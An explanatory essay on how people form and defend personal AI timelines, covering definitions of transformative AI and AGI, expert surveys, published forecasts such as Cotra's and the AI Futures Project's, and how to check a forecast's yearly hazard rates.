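# Why personal AI timelines are hard to state and defend, and what evidence should move them

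## What a personal AI timeline is

A personal AI timeline is one person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or influence, expressed as probabilities across possible dates. For example, someone might give a 15% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, and leave some probability for the next century or never. In conversation, people tend to reduce the estimate to a single year, as in "my timeline is 2035". *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a January 2026 news report in the Irish Examiner, calls such estimates a fixture of AI safety communities and links the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to much shorter timelines.

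Most people come to the question without any such numbers. Over a few years they have watched software learn to draw images from a written description, write fluent prose and then working code, control robots, and predict the shapes of proteins. They feel that something large is coming but can't say how soon. The blog post *2024 AI reflections* shows what such a feeling can be based on. It lists, by year, the releases whose output the blogger had not expected to see for several more quarters. The language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 appear under 2020, the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion under 2021 and 2022, nothing under 2023, and a question mark under 2025. The blogger adds that after an early look at Stable Diffusion, no image model impressed them again, although some later ones were much better. This kind of surprise depends on what one person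 happened to expect that year, and nobody knows how to convert it into dates.

Some people are embarrassed to ask how to form a timeline. One forum user asked "How does one find out their AGI timelines", a question from a private list of those that seemed "too dumb" to ask. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The user wrote that many people had estimates, but it was unclear how they had reached them, and deferring to more senior people was the easy way out.

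### Transformative AI

A date needs an event, and a common choice is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added three more detailed descriptions, any one of which would do:

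- AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI that could perform, for about what people cost, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or behind more than half of world wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

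None of these requires a machine to be conscious, or to match people at everything.

According to Muehlhauser in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They tended to picture a smaller change, perhaps because of the many discussions of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far more modest. To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

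Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a more quantitative working definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. She described AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of about 25. Annual growth would rise from roughly 2.8% to about 32%. Even with these figures, the comparison with past revolutions is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in automating jobs or science to cause change on that scale. Forecasters who prefer a different event, such as AGI, define and date it differently.

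### Why people ask for a date

Many plans take years to produce results, which may come too late if transformative AI arrives first. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether to write a new book, which would take about five years from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book would keep roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and he concludes that he had earlier overrated the argument against writing one. If the chance were 70%, the book would keep only 30% of its value, and a quicker project would probably be better. The same calculation applies to founding a research field, taking a doctorate or rising through a government department.

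Career advisers treat timelines as an input to career decisions. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good through their work, shifted its strategy towards AGI and told readers weighing a similar change to consider whether their actions fit their best-guess timelines. Qureshi reports that its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, sketches three timelines when he explains how the automation of AI research could affect careers. People with a sound timeline can still draw the wrong conclusion from it about what to do. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues against counting a doctorate as so many years' delay to a career, since doctoral students produce research while they study.

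Funders' timelines affect larger sums. Cotra told Filan that what mattered most to Open Philanthropy was whether there was a good case for putting the probability of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years in the tens of percent. If there was, the organisation would spend more on risks from AI and make more specific bets, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps which designs they would use. If she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, the people worth talking to would have been the parents of future AI researchers, and the money would have leaned towards slow, general work, such as programmes for high-school students and long efforts to influence political parties.

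Governments face a similar choice. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China slow it for some years but also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how many years remain. According to Ord, the White House considered this effect when it drafted its controls, but had shorter timelines in mind.

### Median, mode and calibration

When someone does name one year, it may be either the mode or the median of their forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the mode, or modal year, as the year in which the forecaster thinks the event is most likely to arrive, and the median as the time by which the event has a 50% chance of having arrived. The two are the same when a distribution is symmetrical, but timelines rarely are. AI cannot arrive before today but can always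 take longer than anyone expects, so the distribution has a long right tail that makes the median later than the mode.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a probability distribution for when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reads the curve, it peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. He could honestly answer "2028" or "2030", but neither year would convey that range. Similarly, *AI 2027* offered 2027 as a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding, in the Irish Examiner's account, though some of its co-authors held longer timelines.

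A planner who considers only the most likely outcome ignores much of the distribution. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution among American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The next term is the best single guess, but it has about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Numbers like these deserve more trust when the forecaster is well calibrated. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen, and the match holds at 10% and 90% too. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but transformative AI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have to build a track record on nearer-term questions. In December 2024 Cotra registered answers to eleven questions about the state of AI at the end of 2025, five of them on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). When she scored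 herself afterwards on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. After her next round, she judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, that the software engineering forecasts she had made in mid-January already looked much too conservative by February. Two rounds are too few to establish anyone's calibration, but they do let an outsider see which way a forecaster tends to miss.

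### A published timeline: Cotra, August 2022

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a complete example of a personal timeline. In 2020, Cotra had finished a long draft report that used the computing power of the human brain to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Two years later she published her updated view, which put the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She included 2036 to test Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%.

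| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra's date in 2020 | Cotra's date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not given | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

The figures are cumulative, so subtraction gives the probability for any period between two dates. That is 20% for 2030 to 2036, and 40% for everything after 2050, including "never". Converting the figures into a chance for each single year raises further difficulties. Cotra pointed out that half of her probability now fell within about 24 years, from 2026 to 2050, compared with 32 years previously. This band runs from her 10% mark to her 60% mark, so it is not the middle half of her distribution. She chose it because the early years matter more for decisions and are easier to think about. She wrote that if most of the reasoning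 behind her early dates was wrong, her probability would climb only very slowly towards 75%.

In her post, she also called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and expected her numbers to be volatile. She said she would have given meaningfully different estimates in 2020 on a different day or with a different framing. She considered one vaguer conclusion robust, which was that AI might really upend the world within normal planning horizons. Moving her median by ten years did not upend her plans, because she had already steered her career in a direction that suited shorter timelines. She expected the main practical effect to be that she would be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy.

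### What a defensible timeline needs

Anyone who wants to defend a timeline needs a defined event, a distribution over dates, a rule for weighing evidence, and reasons that others can check. Cotra's post contains all four, unlike a bare impression of fast progress, which has none of them.

Without a defined event, two people can argue about their timelines and later disagree about who was right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" and restates it precisely enough to be proved true or false. Careful forecasters have this problem too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, amid news of AI proofs, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely, she found the matter more ambiguous than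 she had assumed (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

The distribution can be simple. Scott Alexander wrote down his views in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* in June 2026, after someone had misinterpreted them. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These three numbers give his median and show that the middle half of his probability covers 18 years, which "2034" alone would not show. Ord suspects that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5", and that most people treat a named year as the point from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

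New evidence appears every week, and without a rule for weighing it, people give the most weight to the most striking demonstration. In her post, Cotra informally weighs evidence by how much it differs from what was expected. Scores on some benchmarks had risen notably faster than forecasters predicted, which moved her towards earlier dates. Businesses had found fewer valuable uses for language models than she expected, which moved her slightly towards later ones. The continued improvement of larger models was perhaps the most impressive news of the three, but it moved her only modestly because her 2020 estimate had already assumed it would probably happen. She also named pressures unrelated to the evidence. A large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which tempted her to move too little, while most of her friends already believed in short timelines and criticised her only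 for moving too slowly.

Outsiders could not check the reasons behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more, but he conceded that his view rested on many undocumented conversations, so he could not expect to be very convincing. Someone replying to the forum user's question about finding a timeline suggested that a listener might ask whether a person's predictions are public, whether they include verifiable steps along the way, whether any have already come true or failed, and whether they come with explicit reasoning. Few people have time to build a case that meets all these tests, so most borrow their timelines from others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* warns that when people don't say whose view they are repeating, listeners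 count each repetition as a new opinion, though all of them may come from the same ten people.

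## Choosing the event to date

People who repeat someone else's date often leave out the event it refers to. If one person says 2034 and another says 2044, they may still agree completely about the technology. The first may mean the year when AI will be able to do most office work, and the second the year when offices will use it for that.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to mix-ups of this kind. They separate technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. Capability arrives once a system exists that could do the work, even if it is never used outside one laboratory. Deployment comes when employers have handed the work over to such systems, and transformation when the economy or society has changed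 as a result.

Scott Alexander separates capability from deployment. His median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, he defines a "diffusion gap" between that point and AI doing half of those jobs in practice. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than 3 years and a 50% chance of lasting less than 10. He estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them, and says that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Adding his two medians gives roughly 2044 for deployment, so he could honestly give either 2034 or 2044 as his timeline, depending on which event he meant.

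Economic transformation can come even later. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues presented three scenarios for AI in 2030 to 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's summary of the results on Klement on Investing, only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year if AI progressed rapidly. Cotra's working definition of transformative AI requires growth of about 32% a year. An economist in Karger's study could therefore expect something close to AGI by 2030 and still think transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, is a long way off.

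### Tasks and occupations

The clearest evidence that the choice of event matters comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 15% of those contacted. The team asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and described that point in two ways.

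One description was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was full automation of labour, which exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to set aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption", so both concern capability.

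The 1,714 people who answered about HLMI (machines better than humans at every task) gave a combined 50% date of 2047, and the 774 who answered about full automation (machines better at every occupation) gave 2116. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. The dates for the two events should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that is better at every task ought to be better at every occupation.

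No respondent gave both forecasts. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the team asked some participants the HLMI question and others the full-automation question. The questions were assigned at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. With groups of this size, chance differences between participants can hardly produce a 69-year gap, so the cause must lie in the questions.

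Half the participants gave the years by which they would put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement. The form of the question also had a large effect, with people who gave years putting HLMI 17 years away and people who gave probabilities putting it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the team weighted them equally.

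In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what respondents imagined 2048 would be like, and whether they really expected AI to do everything better than people and the world to more or less ignore it for several generations. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and wrote that they did not know its cause, but they listed some possible explanations.

Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, respondents who feared a war or a collapse would give later dates. But to give dates 69 years later, they would have to think a disaster was quite likely to delay AI for most of a century.

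The full-automation question also came at the end of a series. Respondents had already estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only thought about "every task" in the abstract.

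The occupations people named give little support to another possible explanation, that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks". The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56.

Or respondents may have dated adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of their report, under human direction and checking, so the mistake shows only that the phrase is easy to misread this way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues dropped the explanations based on physical work and adoption from the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*,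 published in October 2025. They kept the explanation based on differences in the questionnaire, and added that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

Of the two dates, 2047 has more support. The team also asked researchers how far their own area had advanced towards human level since they started in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. Several forecasts by other groups also fall near the HLMI date, including a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Still, progress in one branch of AI is weak evidence about when the last occupation will be automated, and even the HLMI figure fits poorly with other answers in the survey. Respondents expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem,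 such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, three years after they expected machines to be better than people at every task. This suggests that few respondents had compared one milestone with another, although it isn't a strict contradiction, since a machine could outdo every mathematician and still fail to solve such a problem.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

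| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation goes back to the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers in the 2016 round put full automation more than a century away. Since 2022, the date for full automation has moved 66 years earlier and the date for HLMI 18 years earlier. Both changes show that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, but anyone who wants to know when they expect it has to choose one of the two events.

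The newest figures need some care. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10%. According to Portfolio, the researchers think the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so 2042 reflects what respondents thought at the end of 2024. In AI Impacts' account of its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, recommends treating all such dates as rough estimates. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress over the past 18 months.

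### Other definitions in use

HLMI is a demanding standard, because a single task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to delay it. The news site Cybernews used a much looser standard when it polled 103 researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The definition can't account for the whole difference from the last AI Impacts survey, because the Cybernews poll was small and followed nearly two more years of progress. But almost half of its respondents placed AGI in 2028 or earlier, and it is hard to believe that they would say the same of HLMI.

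Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI that depend on whether a system meets specified capability thresholds, some of which involve robotics. The thresholds make the questions easier to settle, but a system could meet them without being generally capable. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

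For one question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute instead described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute at first reported this as an ordinary probability, but restored the original wording after criticism from a commenter called titotal, according to an update in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23%, because some colleagues tend to judge any progress to be rapid.

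The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a higher bar, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Managers inside a company might be able to say which they would choose, but outsiders would have to guess, since a company is unlikely to run the experiment. A company could also reach both milestones with hardly any effect on the rest of the economy.

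The project's third milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution is for the same event. In the later post, Lifland and colleagues omit "cognitive" in one place, writing "virtually all tasks", and elsewhere refer to AI that can automate all white-collar work. They presumably mean the same thing each time, but "virtually all tasks", read literally, would also include physical work such as plumbing.

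| Event | Source of the forecast | Newest date |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | 50% by 2098 |
| HLMI | AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus capability thresholds | Metaculus in 2025, in Grace and colleagues | median 2031 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
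| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | likely during 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone but is forecast to arrive earlier than the Automated Coder, because the Automated Coder medians are from April, before the project sharply revised its forecasts in November 2026. Forecasts made seven months apart shouldn't be combined into one timeline, even when the same people made them.

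### Making "powerful AI by early 2027" testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had summed up the idea as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That phrase is not itself a test, and in late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to write one.

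He began by replacing the comparison with Nobel laureates, which nobody can score, with work that such a system could take over. On his reading, powerful AI could:

- carry AI research forward without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any given company in most of the relevant fields;
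- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt did not require AI to do all this work everywhere at once, since there might not be enough computing power. The forecast fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously can't do any of these things. That is a generous test, because success at any one of them would prevent a clear failure. He thought AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. The other kinds of work could take longer to judge, and the public might not see the evidence if a company kept its best system private.

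Anthropic had not given a probability either. Some of its statements implied a probability above 50%, and others only a substantial chance, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. One miss at those odds would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement. His own probability was about 6%.

Then he worked backwards to find earlier signs. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length and set it to end in March 2027. On this schedule, AI makes research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and usually succeeds at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September it makes them about five times as productive, and by December it has taken over all research engineering. Greenblatt expected AI to make engineers perhaps twice as productive in early 2027 and usually manage tasks of one working day. The two forecasts differ enough by mid-2026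 that people could check them against events months before the deadline. However, Anthropic hadn't endorsed these steps, so a missed step would be evidence against Greenblatt's reconstruction as well as the original forecast.

Greenblatt also showed how a measurable event can be a bad choice. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Greenblatt did not think this had come true, but he also objected to the measure. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet the engineers said it made them only 20–40% faster. The share of lines written by AI could approach 100% without showing how much more work people were getting done.

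### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues attach a condition to their date of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, namely that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This makes it a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if something else is true. To turn it into a plain forecast, one also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the event if a slowdown happens:

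P(event by a date) = P(no slowdown) × P(event if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event if slowdown)

Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if nobody slows down and 20% if somebody does. If they put the chance of a slowdown at 10%, their overall probability is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%. If they raise the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the overall probability falls to 40%, even though they have learned nothing new about the technology.

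For years most forecasters could treat a slowdown as too unlikely to affect their estimates, but that became harder in 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff that he was open to slowing the company's development, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report, which also quotes a Bloomberg Economics analyst who saw safety becoming a more immediate constraint on the leading models. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman agreed with him, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the calls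 insufficient and pointed out that the companies could stop on their own. This evidence doesn't establish how likely a slowdown is, but a forecaster who puts the chance at 10% now needs to argue for that figure.

The condition also makes forecasts harder to score. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If they persuade enough people, 2027 may pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and nobody will find out whether they were right about the technology. They would need to say beforehand what counts as "substantial", since it is unclear whether a two-month pause at one company would qualify if its rivals carried on. The condition in the HLMI question is no clearer, because an agreed pause in AI research may or may not be a "major negative disruption" to science. Anthropic's statement of March 2025, as Greenblatt quotes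 it, has no condition. If powerful AI has not appeared by July 2027, the statement's defenders can still cite the slower pace that Amodei asked for.

Conditional forecasts can also inform policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

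### Whether definitions evade the question

The event to date depends on what the forecast is for. Under the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts announcement of the 2023 results, one reader wrote that AI could kill everyone before anybody had observed either HLMI or full automation of labour, so dates for those events are of little use for judging the danger. Someone with that worry should date the ability to overpower human institutions, which may not require skill at plumbing or retail sales. Someone choosing a trade should date deployment in that trade, and a finance ministry should date a change in growth or wages. Each of them still has to define the event to know which evidence bears on it.

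A more damaging suspicion is that forecasters can use definitions to avoid being proved wrong. Insider.gr reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president hinted that it might begin the era of AGI. Nearly anyone who had predicted AGI for 2026 could claim success by using a loose enough definition, while sceptics could use a strict one to deny for decades that AGI had arrived. Forecasters can prevent this only by fixing the definition before the date arrives, as Greenblatt did for Anthropic.

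People who agree on the event can still disagree about the date. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Greenblatt's 6% and the 50% he attributes to Anthropic are probabilities for the same event by the same deadline. The 44-point gap comes from different expectations about how soon AI will take over engineering work and how much that will speed up research.

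## Turning a view into a probability distribution

Greenblatt's 6% is the probability of one event by one deadline. A timeline needs probabilities for enough deadlines to show how the chance of the event rises over the years. A forecaster can pick several years and estimate the probability of the event by each one, or pick several probabilities and estimate the year when the event becomes that likely to have happened.

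Scott Alexander fixed the probabilities and gave a date for each in his Astral Codex Ten post on when AGI will arrive. He did the same for what he calls the superhuman gap, the time between AGI as he defines it and AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten. Cotra fixed at least one year, 2036, and gave a probability for it.

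Both methods describe the same curve, but in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who gave probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as those who gave years. Each respondent used only one method, so none could notice a conflict in their own answers. Someone working alone can use both, a few days apart, and compare. Suppose she first says 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, and later, thinking only about 2036, says 25%. These figures are consistent, but they imply that the average yearly chance of HLMI arriving, if it hasn't already, jumps from about 3% before 2036 to about 10% after. That jump is hard to see until she converts her answers into yearly chances.

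### Checking the chance for each year

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For the years between two dates, the average rate is:

hazard rate = 1 − (chance of no event by the later date ÷ chance of no event by the earlier date)^(1 ÷ number of years)

In the example, the chance of no event falls from 90% in 2030 to 75% in 2036 and 50% in 2040. That makes the hazard rate 3.0% a year until 2036 and 9.6% a year from then until 2040. She needs a reason for the rate to triple, or she should change one of her figures.

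Cotra's figures of August 2022 imply an 85% chance of no transformative AI by 2030 and a 65% chance of none by 2036. Dividing the second by the first gives a 76.5% chance that it won't arrive in those six years if it hasn't arrived by 2030. The sixth root of 0.765 is about 0.956, so her hazard rate is about 4.4% a year. The same method gives the rates for the other periods.

| Period | Chance of no transformative AI at the start | Chance at the end | Hazard rate per year |
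|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 100% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 90% | 85% | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 85% | 65% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 65% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.2% |

Some readers of Cotra's post objected to the dip in her hazard rate before 2030. One suggested moving her 10% date from 2026 to mid-2027 or 2028, and another suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5%. Either change makes the hazard rate rise steadily until 2040. A third reader thought an early bump could make sense if growth in computing power was about to reach its limit. A fourth worried that by smoothing the numbers, Cotra might lose track of an intuition that 2026 deserved 10%. The test can show that a set of figures has an odd shape, but the forecaster still has to decide which figure is wrong.

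The fall in yearly probability after 2040 drew more criticism. One reader subtracted Cotra's cumulative figures and found 3.75 percentage points a year before 2040 and only 1 point a year after. Subtraction somewhat exaggerates the fall, because only half of the probability remains after 2040. But the hazard rate, which is the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year if it hasn't already, also drops by about two-thirds. The same reader expected that if 2040 came without transformative AI, the chance for the following decade would look much higher than the 20% that Cotra's figures imply.

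Cotra replied that spending on training was rising fast from a low base, so each year had a better chance than the last of producing transformative AI. If the boom did not produce it, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training by the 2040s or 2050s and would find it hard to keep increasing that. The reader accepted that growth would slow but asked how she could be sure it would slow around 2040. If she instead thought the slowdown equally likely to begin in 2040 or 2050, and kept her own hazard rates for before and after it, the chance for the 2040s would be about 34%, and her figure for 2050 would rise from 60% to 67%.

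Doubt about the technology also justifies a falling rate. Suppose someone sees a 70% chance that present methods can lead to transformative AI, and puts the yearly chance of its arrival at 10% if they can and 1% if they can't. The overall hazard rate starts at 7.3%. After 20 years without success, the probability that present methods can do it has fallen to about 26%, and the hazard rate to 3.3%. This gradual decline can't explain a sharp drop in 2040 either. Part of that drop comes from assuming a constant rate between each pair of published figures.

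When a timeline is built from stages with skewed distributions, the medians of the stages don't add up to the median for the total, because a long delay in one stage lengthens the total more than a quick success shortens it. Alexander's median for AGI was about eight years away when he wrote, and his median for the superhuman gap is four years. Adding them gives 12 years, or 2038. If both stages had constant hazard rates and did not affect each other, the median for the total would be about 14 years, or 2040.

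### When a year passes without the event

A forecast changes as time passes without the event, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 60% by the end of 2040. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, 80% of the original probability remains. Half of that is 40 points, so the new median is the date when the original forecast reached 60%, the end of 2040. The median is now five years later, although the forecaster hasn't changed their estimate of the hazard rate in any later year. Someone who compared only the two medians could easily mistake this for a loss of confidence.

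How far the median moves after an uneventful year depends on the shape of the distribution. At a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves back by one year. It moves back by less than a year if the rate will rise, and by more than a year if the rate will fall. Cotra's 2022 figures would put the median at about 2045 once her 10% date of 2026 had passed without transformative AI. That isn't her present view, because she has learned a great deal about AI since 2022.

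Separating the effect of time from the effect of evidence makes revisions easier to interpret. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November. Seven months passing without such AI can explain very little of that change, which he attributed mainly to corrections and new results in his group's forecasting model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had shortened slightly. Time passing without the event can only push a median later, so new evidence must have outweighed that effect.

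### A prior for something that has never happened

A distribution can pass every test of its shape and still have hazard rates ten times too high. For familiar events, forecasters can start from past frequencies, but nobody has built AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) looked for a prior that ignores all evidence about how close researchers are. He considered only how much effort had gone into AI without success and how long comparable projects tend to take. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

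He treated AI research as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the research organisation Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, uses their standard name, Bernoulli trials. They resemble tosses of a coin whose bias nobody knows.

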